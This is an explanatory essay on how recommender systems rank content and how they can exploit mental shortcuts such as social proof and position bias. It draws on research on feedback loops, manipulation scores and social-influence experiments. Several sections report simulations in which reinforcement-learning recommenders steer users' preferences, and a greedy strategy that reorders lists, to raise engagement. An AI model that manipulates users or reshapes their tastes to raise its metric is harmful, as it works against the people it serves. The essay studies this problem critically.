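# Recommender systems that exploit mental shortcuts, and the ethics of building and using them

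## How recommender systems rank items, and the mental shortcuts people bring to them

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items for each user, such as the posts in a social media feed, the next video or the products on a shop's front page. Amazon launched the first widely known one in the late 1990s, and they became central to social media services in the 2010s. They exist because there is far more to see than anyone has time for. Instagram reported that in 2016, before it began ranking its feed, users missed 70 per cent of the posts in it, a figure that the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan cites in *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (2023), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. Any feed has to show posts in some order, and newest-first is only one option.

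Most operators tune their recommenders to raise a measurable quantity, called the system's objective. This is usually some form of engagement, meaning recorded behavior such as clicks, likes, comments, shares and time spent. People often decide quickly what to look at, using mental shortcuts such as trusting what is popular. These shortcuts mostly serve people well, but the worry is that a system can raise its objective by triggering a shortcut in cases where it misleads, even if nobody planned this.

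### One request to a feed

Companies keep much of their ranking code private, but their designs resemble one another closely. *How Platform Recommenders Work* (Thorburn, Bengani and Stray, 2022) draws on company posts, papers by platform employees, journalism and leaked documents to describe four common stages: moderation, candidate generation, ranking and re-ranking. X, formerly Twitter, has published much of the code behind its For You feed, so outsiders can trace in some detail how it handles a request.

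In the first stage, moderation, automated filters remove posts that break the law or the platform's rules. They also flag doubtful posts, which may stay eligible but lose points later. X's filtering is more spread out than the four-stage scheme suggests. According to the documentation accompanying its code (X, 2026), filters that run before scoring remove duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen and anything from accounts the user has blocked or muted. Another filter runs after scoring and removes deleted posts, spam and violent material.

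Next the system finds candidates. A large platform may hold millions of eligible items, and running its best model on all of them for every visitor would take too long, so a faster procedure picks out a few hundred or a few thousand. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) puts the number at about 1,700 posts in the code X released in 2025. Some come from accounts the user follows. To find the rest, X now uses two neural networks. One turns the user's history into a long list of numbers, and the other does the same for every post. The system then retrieves the posts whose numbers best match the user's.

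In the ranking stage, a larger model estimates how likely the user is to like each candidate post, reply to it, repost it, open its photo or linger over it, and how likely they are to mute the author or report the post. A formula combines these estimates into one score, and the system sorts the posts by it. Because the system scores each post separately, the top of the list can be repetitive, with five posts about the same political row. Re-ranking corrects for this. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* (2026), a blogger's AI-assisted reading of the code X released in August 2026, gives the rule for repeated authors: the first post from an account keeps its whole score, the second 62.5 per cent, the third 43.75 per cent, and no post drops below 25 per cent. According to the same reading, X selects 50 posts and shows 35, so that late checks can remove a few without leaving gaps.

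The outline is fairly reliable because several kinds of source agree on it, but the details are less certain. Bekavac and Mayer found 13 points at which the running code depends on a model, list or setting missing from the 2025 release, and the components that filter and rank posts were among the hardest to inspect. Outsiders also cannot confirm that the published code is the code in use.

### Predicting one user from many others

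The ranking model has to infer what a user wants from a record of what that user and many other people did. Narayanan explains that the model estimates how people similar to the user responded to similar posts. Similarity between users can be based on whom they follow, or on age, language and location, but past behaviour counts for most, largely because there is so much of it. He estimates that someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years leaves a record of over half a million videos, watched or skipped.

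In this approach, two users are similar if they have engaged with many of the same posts, and two posts are similar if many of the same users have engaged with them. Nobody has to specify what the users or posts have in common. Some Black Netflix users complained that the service seemed to choose film thumbnails based on race, and the company replied that it never asks users for their race. Narayanan thinks both claims can be true, because viewing history reflects race to some degree, so a system that sorts people by viewing history can also end up sorting them by race.

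The predictions about any one person are usually wrong. According to Narayanan, users engage with under 1 per cent of recommended posts on most platforms, and a little over 5 per cent on TikTok. But across millions of users, the method does well both at finding what will be widely popular and at matching obscure material to the few who like it.

A behavioural signal is a preference that a system infers from what someone does, such as how long they watch a video. Companies rely on these signals because people produce them constantly, whereas few people fill in surveys or press a thumbs-up button. YouTube's researchers gave that reason in 2016 for training on completed views. But behaviour is hard to interpret. In *Recommended Selves*, a philosophical paper on whether recommenders help people to be authentic, Brown (2026) imagines scrolling past one video and stopping at another for twelve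 seconds. The system would record the same twelve seconds whether he liked the video, found it eye-catching but a waste of time, watched it because he hated it, or stopped because his spouse had started talking to him.

### What goes into the score

Brown reproduces a simplified scoring formula from Thorburn and colleagues, with illustrative numbers:

Score = 1 × P(like) + 3 × P(comment) + 10 × P(share) + 4 × (expected dwell time) − 6 × P(fake account) − 7 × P(low-quality news) − 10 × P(clickbait)

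P(like) is the estimated probability that this user will like this post if they see it, and P(comment) and P(share) are the same estimates for commenting and sharing. Expected dwell time is an estimate of how long the user will look at the post. The last three terms are the probabilities that a fake account published the post, that it is poor journalism, and that it is clickbait, meaning its headline was written to get clicks regardless of the content. The numbers in front are weights that set how much each estimate contributes.

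In an invented example, a friend's holiday photo has a 20 per cent chance of a like, 2 per cent of a comment and 1 per cent of a share, with six seconds of expected viewing. With viewing time counted in minutes, it scores 0.20 + 0.06 + 0.10 + 0.40, or 0.76. A news item with an indignant tone has only a 5 per cent chance of a like, but 10 per cent of a comment, 5 per cent of a share and twelve seconds of expected viewing, so it scores 1.65 before penalties. If the classifiers give it a 3 per cent chance of being low-quality news and a 6 per cent chance of being clickbait, the penalties subtract 0.81. Its final score of 0.84 still ranks it above the photo, though a 7 per cent chance of being clickbait would put it below.

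*Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026) distinguishes predicting how users will react from deciding how much each reaction counts. The second is a judgement by the platform, which can easily change it. X gave a predicted reply a weight of 13.5 in 2023 and 5.0 in August 2026. A like had a weight of 0.5 on both dates. If Mick's *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, another AI-assisted reading of the code, is right, the weight of a like had risen to 0.708 by December.

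*A Like Is Worth 0.5* points out that these weights multiply the predicted probability that the viewer will act, not a count of what others have done. In August a report had a weight of −234 and a like had a weight of 0.5, so people wrongly concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. Reports are so rare that the predicted probability of one would hardly affect the order without a very large weight.

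Because the terms are added together, a high value on one can make up for a low value on another. Li and Gao particularly object to this feature. They class likes and reposts as fast reactions, because they take one click and often no reading, and replies and quotations as slow ones. They note that a post can rank highly if it is expected to get enough likes, even if few people are expected to reply. In their collection of posts from the 2024 American election, replies made up 33.0 per cent of the engagement with an average post linking to a low-credibility source, compared with 46.4 per cent for a post with the same total engagement linking to a high-credibility source. The classification is rough, since an angry reply can take less thought than a considered repost, but likes can make up for a lack of replies in the score however the two are classed.

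According to Thorburn and colleagues, no real platform ranks on engagement alone, and the penalties in the formula are one sign of that. Companies want revenue and users who keep coming back, but they have no good way to trace either to a single post. They use clicks and viewing time as proxies because both can be measured immediately for every post. These proxies can fail. Before 2012, YouTube ranked videos by how likely people were to click, and clickbait thumbnails dominated until the company switched to expected watch time. Facebook found that showing more notifications raised engagement in the short run but lowered it over a year.

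### Heuristics, and two views of them

A heuristic is a quick rule of judgement that relies on a cue instead of full deliberation. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman gave the classic account in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974). Their first example is that people judge distance partly by sharpness, so a hazy mountain looks farther away than a crisp one. This rule is useful because distant things generally do look hazier, but on a misty day it makes everything seem farther away than it is. A cognitive bias is a predictable error like this, which a heuristic produces when its cue is misleading.

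They found the same pattern in other judgements. More English words have R as their third letter than begin with R, but most people think the opposite. Words come to mind more readily by their first letter, and people judge how common something is by how easily they can recall it. This usually works, since common things are easier to remember.

Tversky and Kahneman called heuristics useful on the whole. Later research nonetheless focused on the errors they cause, and a rival tradition considers the resulting picture lopsided. That tradition goes back to Herbert Simon, who argued in the 1950s that the textbook ideal of rational choice, in which a person surveys every option and works out the best, requires knowledge and computing power that nobody has. People do better to search until they find something good enough and then stop. Simon called rationality within such limits "bounded rationality".

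Gerd Gigerenzer went further and argued that a rule that ignores information can be more accurate than one that uses all of it. His best-known example, "take the best", compares two options on the most reliable cue and looks at the next cue only if the first does not separate them. To guess which of two cities is larger, one might check whether either is the capital, then whether either has a football team in the top division, and stop at the first difference. In 1999 Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein compared the rule with multiple regression, a standard statistical method that weighs every cue, on 20 real-world problems. On fresh cases the simple rule was right 71 per cent of the time and regression 68 per cent, because regression had been fitted too closely to chance patterns in the original cases.

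A three-point margin on problems with few past cases to learn from does not prove that shortcuts win everywhere. Gigerenzer claims that a heuristic is good or bad only in relation to an environment, and Tversky and Kahneman's example of the misty mountain supports the same conclusion. The two schools disagree about how often ordinary environments mislead people. A feed is an unusual environment because a ranking system has already chosen what appears in it, so a cue that is reliable offline may not be reliable there.

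### Five shortcuts that matter for feeds and shops

Social proof, a term the psychologist Robert Cialdini made popular, means taking other people's behaviour as evidence of what is good, true or expected. The cue is a crowd or a count, which normally indicates that others know something. For example, a full restaurant probably serves better food than the empty one next door.

People also notice threatening or hostile things sooner than pleasant ones, and give them more weight. An alarming sight or tone normally indicates danger, and overlooking a real danger does more harm than reacting to a false alarm.

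In anchoring, the cue is a number that a person encounters before making an estimate. Such numbers are normally informative; a house's asking price, for example, is a guide to its value. But Tversky and Kahneman found that a number from a rigged wheel of fortune also shifted people's estimates. The median estimate of the African share of United Nations members was 25 per cent when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45 per cent when it stopped at 65.

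Shoppers who cannot judge an option by itself often compare it with the options beside it. If one camera is plainly better than another at the same price, that is normally a sign of good value, provided the worse camera is typical of what the market offers.

Last, people tend to prefer a reward now to a larger one later, even when they would choose the larger one if both were some way off. The cue is that the reward is within reach, which normally means it is certain, whereas a promised reward may never come. The shortcut fails when the later reward is also certain, as with an hour of sleep.

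## What counts as exploiting a shortcut, and how a system learns to do it without being told

A recommender exploits a mental shortcut when it shows a cue that misleads in that case, when its objective rises as a result, and when the user ends up worse off by their own considered standards. Those standards reflect what the user would want after thinking about it, which may not be what they clicked on. Triggering a shortcut isn't enough to count as exploitation, because a recommender can hardly avoid doing so. Every list has a top, and most items come with a picture, a price or a count of likes.

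### Three test cases

A bookshop with an honest bestseller list profits from a mental shortcut without exploiting it. Readers treat popularity as a sign of quality, so the list sells books. But the sales figures are true, and a novel that many people have bought is somewhat more likely to be good than one chosen at random.

A thumbnail showing a film star who never appears in the video counts as exploiting a shortcut, at least if the system ranks by clicks. People click because of the face, which raises the click count, and they lose two minutes on a video they would have skipped had the picture been accurate. The same thumbnail might not count if the system ranks by viewing time and most people leave after three seconds. The creator has still deceived them, but the system gains almost nothing because the thumbnail does little for the video's score.

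Suppose a shop recommends prams for months to someone who once bought one as a present. The shopper is irritated and the shop sells no more prams. The shop has made a bad prediction, but it is not exploiting the shopper, because nobody benefits.

The condition about considered standards is the hardest to check, because no log records them. It also keeps a good deal of ordinary pleasure from counting as exploitation. Someone who enjoys lurid headlines, knows that they are lurid and would choose them again tomorrow is not worse off by their own standards. Schedl, Lesota and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Cognitive Biases in the Recommendation Ecosystem*, argue that some biases can even help users if a recommender takes account of them. One of their examples is cultural homophily, a preference for things from one's own culture. A music service that allowed for it might serve its listeners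 better. Their three small experiments are better evidence that such biases appear in recommendation data than of how much anyone gains.

Nothing in the definition requires intent, and whether unintended exploitation also counts as manipulation is a separate question, which a later section takes up.

Fraud by outsiders is a different problem. A seller who buys five-star reviews uses social proof to mislead shoppers, and the recommender then works from corrupted data. If the system promotes the product and the shop's sales rise, the system is also exploiting the false cue, even though the seller planted it. The two problems still need different remedies. Catching the fraudster deals with the fake reviews, but a fraud filter would not remove the clicks on the film star's face, because those clicks are genuine.

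### How a bias gets into the ranking

Suppose a bias leads people to click on something they would not choose on reflection. The system logs the click but not the reason for it, so training treats it the same as a click that came from real interest. The next version of the model predicts more clicks for items with similar features and ranks them higher. More people then see those items and click on them because of the same bias, and those clicks train the version after that.

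Researchers have described several ways this loop can start. *Causal Inference in Recommender Systems* (2022), a survey, describes item features that attract clicks by themselves, as the thumbnail does, and so distort the estimate of what users like. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) lists position bias, the extra attention people give to items at the top, and conformity bias, where feedback follows public opinion more than the user's own taste. *Modeling Recommender Ecosystems* (2023) notes that a recommender may itself partly create the popularity that it then treats as evidence of preference.

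A system can learn to exploit a shortcut even when its maker doesn't profit from it. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2023), in *The Inversion Problem*, imagine a smart pantry that restocks itself by observing what its owner eats. The owner cannot resist Doritos and has kept the habit in check by buying only small bags. Because the Doritos disappear quickly, the pantry orders larger bags, then more of them. Its manufacturer earns nothing from the extra crisps and only wants a satisfied owner who will tell friends about the product. The pantry still fails because it learns to predict what the owner will eat, when its builders hoped it would learn what the owner prefers.

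They call this an inversion problem because the designer has data only on behaviour and must infer a mental state from it. A larger dataset would improve forecasts of what the pantry's owner will eat, but it would not show which snacks the owner regrets. To infer regret, the designer also needs a theory of how people come to act against their own wishes.

In *Automating Automaticity*, Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023) tested part of the loop on real people. They studied people's bias towards their own group, which psychologists find is stronger in snap decisions than in slow ones. In their model, a user clicks on a post worth u to them with probability logistic(u) if it comes from their own group, and logistic(u × (1 − b)) if it comes from another group. The logistic function turns any number into a probability, and the bias b is larger when people are rushing.

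Suppose, with invented numbers, that a post from another group is worth 1.0 to the user and a post from the user's own group is worth 0.7. If the user is choosing slowly and b is 0.1, the click probabilities are 71 and 67 per cent, and a ranking by clicks puts the better post first. If the user is scrolling fast and b is 0.5, the click probability for the better post drops to 62 per cent and the other post ranks first, even though the user's preferences haven't changed.

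In a laboratory experiment, participants chose among films that strangers had recommended. The researchers randomly gave each stranger a name that suggested either the participant's own group or another one, and they made some participants hurry. Those who hurried favoured their own group more strongly. The researchers then trained one recommender on the hurried choices and another on the unhurried ones. The one trained on hurried choices ranked recommendations from the other group lower.

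They then audited Facebook, asking users how much they wanted to see each post. In the United States, the News Feed ranked posts from friends of another race below posts from friends of the same race, even when users said they wanted to see both equally. On average, posts from the user's own group in the least-wanted quarter ranked nearly as high as posts from the other group in the next quarter up. In India, they found the same pattern between Hindus and Muslims. They detected no bias in People You May Know, Facebook's tool for suggesting new friends, where users say they choose more deliberately. The two tools differ in other ways too, so the audit is weaker evidence about snap judgements than the experiment, but it suggests that the effect is large enough to find in a working product.

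A recommender can also spread a bias to people who never had it. It scores each post by how users responded to similar ones, so when some users make snap judgements against one group's posts, its estimate falls for every post from that group, including posts that no one was biased against. Agan and colleagues also found early signs that the bias can reinforce itself. Because people read from the top, a biased ranking led to more biased choices than a random order did. The researchers did not retrain the system over many rounds, so how far the bias would grow is unknown.

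The loop amplifies only the biases that raise the metric the system optimizes. YouTube's switch to watch time reduced the reward for false thumbnails but presumably increased it for videos that are hard to stop watching.

### Products that look better than they are

Even a company that wants repeat custom may profit from misleading people, depending on how long they take to find out. In *When Big Data Enables Behavioral Manipulation*, Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2024) used a mathematical model to work out when this happens. A platform offers a user one product at a time. Each product is either good or bad, and the user can learn which only by using it. A bad product eventually produces bad news, which proves that it is bad. But some bad products start out "glossy" and produce no bad news until the gloss wears off. The gloss wears off at a rate ρ, so a low ρ means that it lasts a long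 time.

The platform charges what the user expects the product to be worth, which equals the user's estimate of the probability that it is good. If neither side knows which products are glossy, the platform offers the most promising product until bad news about it arrives, then moves to the next most promising. The user's beliefs are accurate on average, so the user breaks even.

The economists then let the platform learn from data on similar users which products are glossy, without the user realising that it knows. Suppose the user thinks products A and B each have a one in two chance of being good, and half of all bad products are glossy, but no good ones are. The platform sees that A is glossy, and therefore bad, and that B is not glossy, which raises the true chance that B is good to two in three.

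If the gloss never wears off, the user never learns that A is worthless. Each week without bad news makes the user more confident, and the price of A rises from 0.50 towards 0.67. B has a one-in-three chance of producing bad news, after which the platform can charge nothing for it. The platform therefore recommends A. If the gloss wears off quickly, the user will soon discover that A is worthless, so the platform does better by recommending B. The user then pays 0.50 at first for a product with a two-in-three chance of being good.

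So the same data help users when gloss is short-lived and hurt them when it lasts, and the platform profits either way. Acemoglu and colleagues also show that a wider range of products can make things worse, because each extra product gives the platform another chance to find a glossy one. This happens when gloss lasts, users cannot easily tell products apart in advance, and the range is already large enough. They published the model, with the same three results, in *American Economic Review: Insights* in 2025.

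The harm depends on users not understanding what the platform knows. If they understood, they could treat any unexpected offer as a trick. Acemoglu and colleagues point out that in one possible outcome, the platform could then make no use of its information. They leave open whether users would eventually learn what the platform knows. The model uses no data, so it predicts the direction of the effect but not its size. Their examples include games such as *Candy Crush* and *FarmVille*, which often let newcomers succeed early and then sell them extras.

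Clickbait thrived even though the gloss of a false thumbnail lasts only a few seconds, because a ranker that scores only clicks is rewarded before the video starts. This doesn't contradict the model, in which the platform maximizes all its future sales and so avoids products that will soon disappoint.

### Measuring exploitation with simulated users

A new algorithm may get more clicks because it predicts users' preferences better or because it triggers their biases more effectively, and the click count doesn't distinguish the two. *Understanding or Manipulation* (Zhu, Qin and colleagues, 2022) introduces a simulation called Mirror to separate them.

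Mirror first shows each simulated user every item alone, with no history, and records the probability of a click. These probabilities represent the user's initial preferences, and the items with the highest probabilities are the user's favourites. Mirror then generates training data, trains a recommender on it, and lets it rank lists for the same users. It measures the click-through rate (CTR), which is the share of displayed items that the user clicks, and the favourite click-through ratio (FCTR), which is the share of those clicks that go to initial favourites.

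Mirror compares each ranked list, D, with an unbiased ranking of the same items, U, which in effect puts them in order of the user's initial preference. The manipulation score is

ManiScore = exp( max{(FCTR_U − FCTR_D) / (FCTR_U + FCTR_D), 0} + max{(CTR_D − CTR_U) / (CTR_D + CTR_U), 0} )

The first term grows as favourites' share of clicks falls, and the second grows as total clicks rise. A score of 1 means that neither has happened. (One sentence in the paper reverses the signs of these relationships, contradicting the formula.) If an algorithm raises the CTR from 0.30 to 0.36 while the FCTR falls from 0.60 to 0.45, the first term is 0.15/1.05, or 0.143, and the second is 0.06/0.66, or 0.091. The score is exp(0.234), about 1.26.

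The most informative of the four experiments simulated users with a neural network trained to imitate clicks in real search sessions. Zhu and colleagues compared two simple rankers, DeepFM and LambdaFM, which score each item separately, with SetRank, a reranker that accounts for how the items in a list affect one another. Half the training data came from the unbiased order, and half came from a "greedy" strategy that had access to the model of user responses and always chose the order with the most clicks.

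| Method | CTR | FCTR | ManiScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased order | 0.196 | 0.838 | 1 |
| DeepFM (simple ranker) | 0.201 | 0.747 | 1.12 |
| LambdaFM (simple ranker) | 0.201 | 0.719 | 1.15 |
| SetRank (reranker) | 0.203 | 0.729 | 1.14 |
| Greedy order | 0.232 | 0.550 | 1.38 |

By changing only the order of items, the greedy strategy got 18 per cent more clicks than the unbiased one, but the share of clicks going to favourites fell from 84 to 55 per cent. It often gained clicks by showing a middling item before the best one, which made both look better to the simulated user than they did in the opposite order. Experiments on people have found related comparison effects.

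Zhu and colleagues conclude that rerankers are more likely to use such effects than simple rankers. The table supports this only in part. SetRank scores above DeepFM, but its CTR is just 1 per cent higher, and LambdaFM, a simple ranker, has the highest score of the three. Their results with purely greedy training data support the conclusion more clearly. DeepFM placed the user's favourite item at position 2.56 out of five on average, while SetRank placed it at 3.00, no better than chance.

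The training data mattered at least as much as the algorithm. In general, the more of it came from the greedy strategy, the more clicks the trained systems got and the fewer of those clicks went to favourites. Through the same learning loop, a system that was never instructed to exploit anyone learns to do so from the records of one that was.

ManiScore can penalise a recommender for helping listeners discover music they like. Suppose a new order leaves clicks on favourites unchanged but adds clicks on other items, raising the CTR from 0.30 to 0.40. The favourites' share of clicks falls from 0.60 to 0.45 because the total is larger, and the score is 1.33, which is worse than the 1.26 in the earlier example, where clicks on favourites fell by a tenth. If the extra clicks went to a band that the listener had never heard of and came to love, the recommender deserves credit. Discovery alone does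 not explain the experiment's result, though, because multiplying the averages in the table suggests that clicks on favourites fell by about a fifth under the greedy order.

The score also rises when a system merely makes mistakes. It adds two terms together, so a ranker that misplaces favourites and gains no clicks scores above 1, although this is the pram case and exploits nobody. The score can also miss the most obvious exploitation. The lone-item test removes the influence of neighbouring items but leaves the item's own packaging in place, so a false thumbnail that people click on its own would count as a favourite. Mirror measures how far the arrangement of a list pulls clicks away from what people would click without it. Simulated users cannot report regret, so the condition about considered standards remains untested.

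### When the user becomes the thing to change

Mirror can also simulate a series of recommendations to the same user. In one experiment, a strategy that planned ahead got fewer clicks than the unbiased one for the first nine rounds and more from the tenth onwards. It had steered users towards topics with better material, which kept them on the service longer, and their tastes had changed in the process.

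A myopic recommender looks for the item that will do best with the user as they are now, but one that maximises engagement over weeks can also raise its score by changing the user. Some tastes are easier to satisfy than others, because there is more material for them, or because people who have them react more strongly or more predictably. If a sequence of recommendations happens to move users towards such tastes, long-run engagement rises and the system learns to repeat the sequence. Such systems usually use reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time.

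By 2022 several simulations had shown this happening. In one of the first, by Evans and Kasirzadeh, a simple learning program came to tamper with users' political preferences once the simulation assumed that seeing opposing views makes people more polarised (described in Sparr, 2022, *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*).

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, measured the effect and proposed a remedy. They represented each user's taste as a direction on a circle and started everyone near 130 degrees. Users with tastes near 80 or 270 degrees chose less randomly, so a system could get more engagement from them. A system trained by reinforcement learning moved users' tastes away from their starting point and gathered them in one region. It got 7.49 units of engagement,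 against 5.71 for a myopic system. Judged by the tastes users had at the start, however, the items they consumed under reinforcement learning were worth almost nothing, scoring −0.08 against 1.99 for the myopic system.

The proposed remedy is to stop treating such shifts as free. Carroll and colleagues replace plain engagement with a sum of three quantities:

engagement by current tastes + ν₁ × value by initial tastes + ν₂ × value by "natural" tastes

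Natural tastes are those the user would have developed on a feed of random items, a rough substitute for having no recommender. The weights ν₁ and ν₂ set how much the two comparisons count. A system can still lead users to new interests, but it gets little credit if what it shows them suits neither their initial tastes nor their natural ones. With equal weights, reinforcement learning scored 5.28 on engagement, and its value judged by initial tastes rose from −0.08 to 6.21.

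The researchers call the loss of engagement slight, but it is 30 per cent, and it leaves the system with less engagement than the myopic one. They also judged the penalised system by the sum of the same three quantities it had trained on, so it was bound to score well if the training worked. They acknowledge that they designed the simulation so that the incentive would appear. A stronger result is that the method still worked without access to users' true tastes. When they trained both versions on a model of users learned from past choices, the penalised one still scored far higher on the combined measure, 15.52 to 3.36.

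*Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath, 2025) shows that tastes can shift even when the algorithm has no incentive to shift them. The algorithm it studies treats tastes as fixed and tries to learn them, while users drift towards whatever it recommends. The more it relies on its existing estimates instead of experimenting, the more it can polarise users. Shortening a system's planning horizon would therefore remove its incentive to shift tastes but wouldn't stop them from shifting.

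Most of these models treat users as passive, but real people sometimes notice the feed's influence. *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025) compares ways of responding to a feed on a controversial subject. A user who keeps clicking at a steady rate ends up with an opinion partway between their original one and the feed's. One who gradually clicks less drifts back to their original opinion, and one who keeps adjusting their clicking can hold the drift within a limit they choose. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) adds friends to the model and finds conditions under which the feed eventually stops affecting the resisting user directly. Both papers' results are mathematical and depend on users being able to tell that their opinions are moving.

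Long-horizon optimisation is now in use. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) reports experiments on a live platform with a system trained on what users did after a recommendation, including negative reactions and runs of viewing from one item to the next. In these experiments, the system increased both engagement and retention, meaning how many users kept coming back. Retention figures cannot show whether people stayed because the service suited them better or because it had changed what they wanted.

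*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes a stricter control than Carroll's, called "bounded influence". It compares a user's expected preferences under the system with those under a baseline, and limits how far the two may diverge in a single step and in total over a period. In Carroll's sum, a large enough gain in engagement can outweigh a shift in tastes, which a fixed limit prevents. Both proposals depend on the baseline. A fifteen-year-old's tastes will change a great deal in a year even without a recommender, so somebody has to decide how much change to expect before measuring how much the system added.

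## Social pressure: popularity counts, comments and the appearance of agreement

Even an accurate bestseller list is weaker evidence of quality than it appears if many buyers chose a book because it was on the list. A thousand sales could come from a thousand people who each judged the book for themselves, or from fifty who did and 950 who copied them.

Other people's behaviour can influence a user in three ways. A high download count can be evidence that a song is worth hearing. A count can also create pressure to conform, so that someone likes a post because their group seems to approve of it, whatever their own opinion. Finally, some features make a user feel obliged to a particular person. A read receipt shows the sender that a friend has opened the message, so not replying can seem rude. Snapchat's streaks count the consecutive days on which two friends have sent each other pictures,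 and the count resets to zero if either misses a day.

Ranking can reinforce each of these pressures. A popular song moves up the chart, more people hear it because it is near the top, and some of them download it. A post that a group applauds reaches more of the group, who take the applause as a sign of what everyone thinks and join in. When someone answers a friend out of duty, the system treats the reply like any other and shows them more of the friend's posts, which they may also feel obliged to answer.

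*The Influence of the Vocal Few* (Donati and Song, 2026) cites two earlier studies in which people engaged more with an ad when they could see which friends had liked it. A friend's taste may be a good guide to one's own, people may want to fit in, or they may like what a friend likes as a courtesy. These three explanations are hard to separate in practice.

### The same songs in eight worlds

To find out how much of a hit's success comes from copying, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, offered the same songs to several separate groups of similar listeners. They recruited 14,341 people, mostly through a site for teenagers, to a website called Music Lab, where participants could play, rate and download 48 songs by unknown bands. One group saw only the names of the bands and songs. The researchers divided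 everyone else at random into eight "worlds" and also showed them how many earlier participants in their own world had downloaded each song. The counts in each world started from zero.

The researchers measured a song's quality by its share of downloads in the group without counts, where people chose for themselves. Downloads were more unequal in all eight worlds than in that group, so popular songs became more popular and unpopular ones less so. Success also became harder to predict. Salganik and colleagues compared each song's share of downloads between every pair of worlds, so a song with 8 per cent in one and 2 per cent in another had a gap of six points. The average gap was larger than the one between two random halves of the group without counts. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any result was possible for the rest.

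The researchers ran the experiment with two layouts. The first placed the songs at random in a grid, so download counts could influence listeners only through the displayed numbers. The second listed the songs in one column with the most downloaded at the top, and the songs' success became both more unequal and less predictable. The researchers attribute this to a stronger social signal, but the column also put popular songs where people look first, so part of the increase may be position bias. A feed that ranks by popularity and displays the counts produces both social influence and position bias.

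The counts in Music Lab were true. In a follow-up, *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), Salganik and Watts showed 12,207 people an inverted chart that presented the least popular songs as the most popular. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time, but the overall ranking did not stay inverted, partly because the very best songs regained their popularity.

### One extra vote

Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor tested a much smaller distortion on a working news site, which they could not name. Over five months, they randomly assigned a first vote to some of the users' comments. According to the encyclopedia article *Social influence bias*, 4,049 of the 101,281 comments received an up-vote, 1,942 received a down-vote, and the rest served as a comparison. Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, explains that they had to assign the votes at random because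 a comment with a high score may simply be good.

According to MIT News, the next viewer was 32 per cent more likely to up-vote a comment that had received the artificial up-vote, and the comment's final score was 25 per cent higher on average. One vote could matter this much partly because each comment received so few. UPI (2013) reported 308,515 ratings in all, about three per comment. Artificial down-votes attracted more down-votes, but also more up-votes from people who seemed to be correcting them, and the two cancelled out. Herding appeared in politics, business, and culture and society, but not in economics, IT, general news or "fun".

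Taylor concludes that the up-vote worked at least partly by changing opinions, not only by attracting a different set of voters. The researchers followed the same users over time and found little sign that the mix of voters had changed. More people voted, but the share of up-votes also rose within groups of similar users. The experiment does not show whether readers came to think better of a comment or were going along with the crowd.

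That site listed comments by time, so a vote changed a comment's score but not its position. On Reddit, votes change both. Glenski and Weninger (2016), in *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, cast random votes on tens of thousands of Reddit posts and comments. An up-vote raised the final score of posts by 11 per cent on average but did not reliably help comments. A down-vote lowered the final score of posts by 5 per cent and of comments by 37 per cent. A few very large scores dominate these averages, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

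Reddit's users did not correct the scores of down-voted comments as users of the other site had. One possible reason is that Reddit shows only the top 200 comments by default, so few readers see a comment that sinks early on a busy post and can correct its score. Another is that Reddit users may have fewer friends on the site to step in for them. Watts, commenting on the earlier experiment for MIT News, described the corrections as "friends" stepping in, whereas Glenski and Weninger found that over 99.9 per cent of Reddit comments replied to someone the commenter had never replied to before. Because the two sites differ in both respects, comparing them cannot show which matters more.

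### Two comments under a post

Donati and Song studied comments rather than votes, working with Color of Change, an American racial justice organisation. They first showed its ads to about 135,000 Facebook users to see who would respond. In strongly Democratic areas, about 10 per cent of the people reached left a like or another one-click reaction, nearly all of them supportive. Only 0.8 per cent wrote a comment, and more than half of those comments took a conservative position, so the comments were a misleading guide to local opinion.

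In March and April 2025, the researchers showed a post on environmental justice to about a million other users. Each user saw the post with no comments, two supportive comments, two opposing comments, or one of each. Real users had written all the comments in the first stage, and software hid any new ones. The researchers also told Facebook to reach as many people as possible, because its usual method of targeting likely responders could have given each version a different audience.

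| Share of people reached who… | No comments | Supportive | Mixed | Opposing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| expanded the post | 0.254% | +0.049 | +0.049 | +0.048 |
| reacted, commented or shared | 0.020% | −0.003* | +0.002* | +0.009 |
| clicked the link | 0.228% | +0.003* | +0.012* | +0.034 |

*Changes are in percentage points; an asterisk marks a change too small to distinguish from chance.*

Facebook hides the text of comments on ads until a user expands the post, so at first people saw only a counter showing 20 to 40 comments. The counter raised expansions by about a fifth, whatever the comments said. Once people could read the comments, opposing ones increased reactions, comments and shares by 43 per cent, but only from roughly 50 to roughly 75 in a group of about 264,000 people. Most of the additional responses supported the post, so the hostile comments probably provoked its supporters more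 than they turned people against it.

Clicks don't measure what silent readers came to think, so the researchers also surveyed 3,868 people, who saw three such posts with supportive comments, opposing comments or none. Everyone entered a lottery and could pledge part of any winnings to Color of Change. Without comments, 73 per cent pledged something. Opposing comments lowered that share by 5.3 percentage points and made attitudes towards the organisation slightly less favourable, by 0.12 standard deviations. Supportive comments made no clear difference to either. Democrats who read opposing comments came to believe that fewer of the other participants held progressive views. Republicans showed no clear change in this belief but also pledged less, so misjudging other participants' views explains at most part of the effect. Some readers may have found the comments persuasive.

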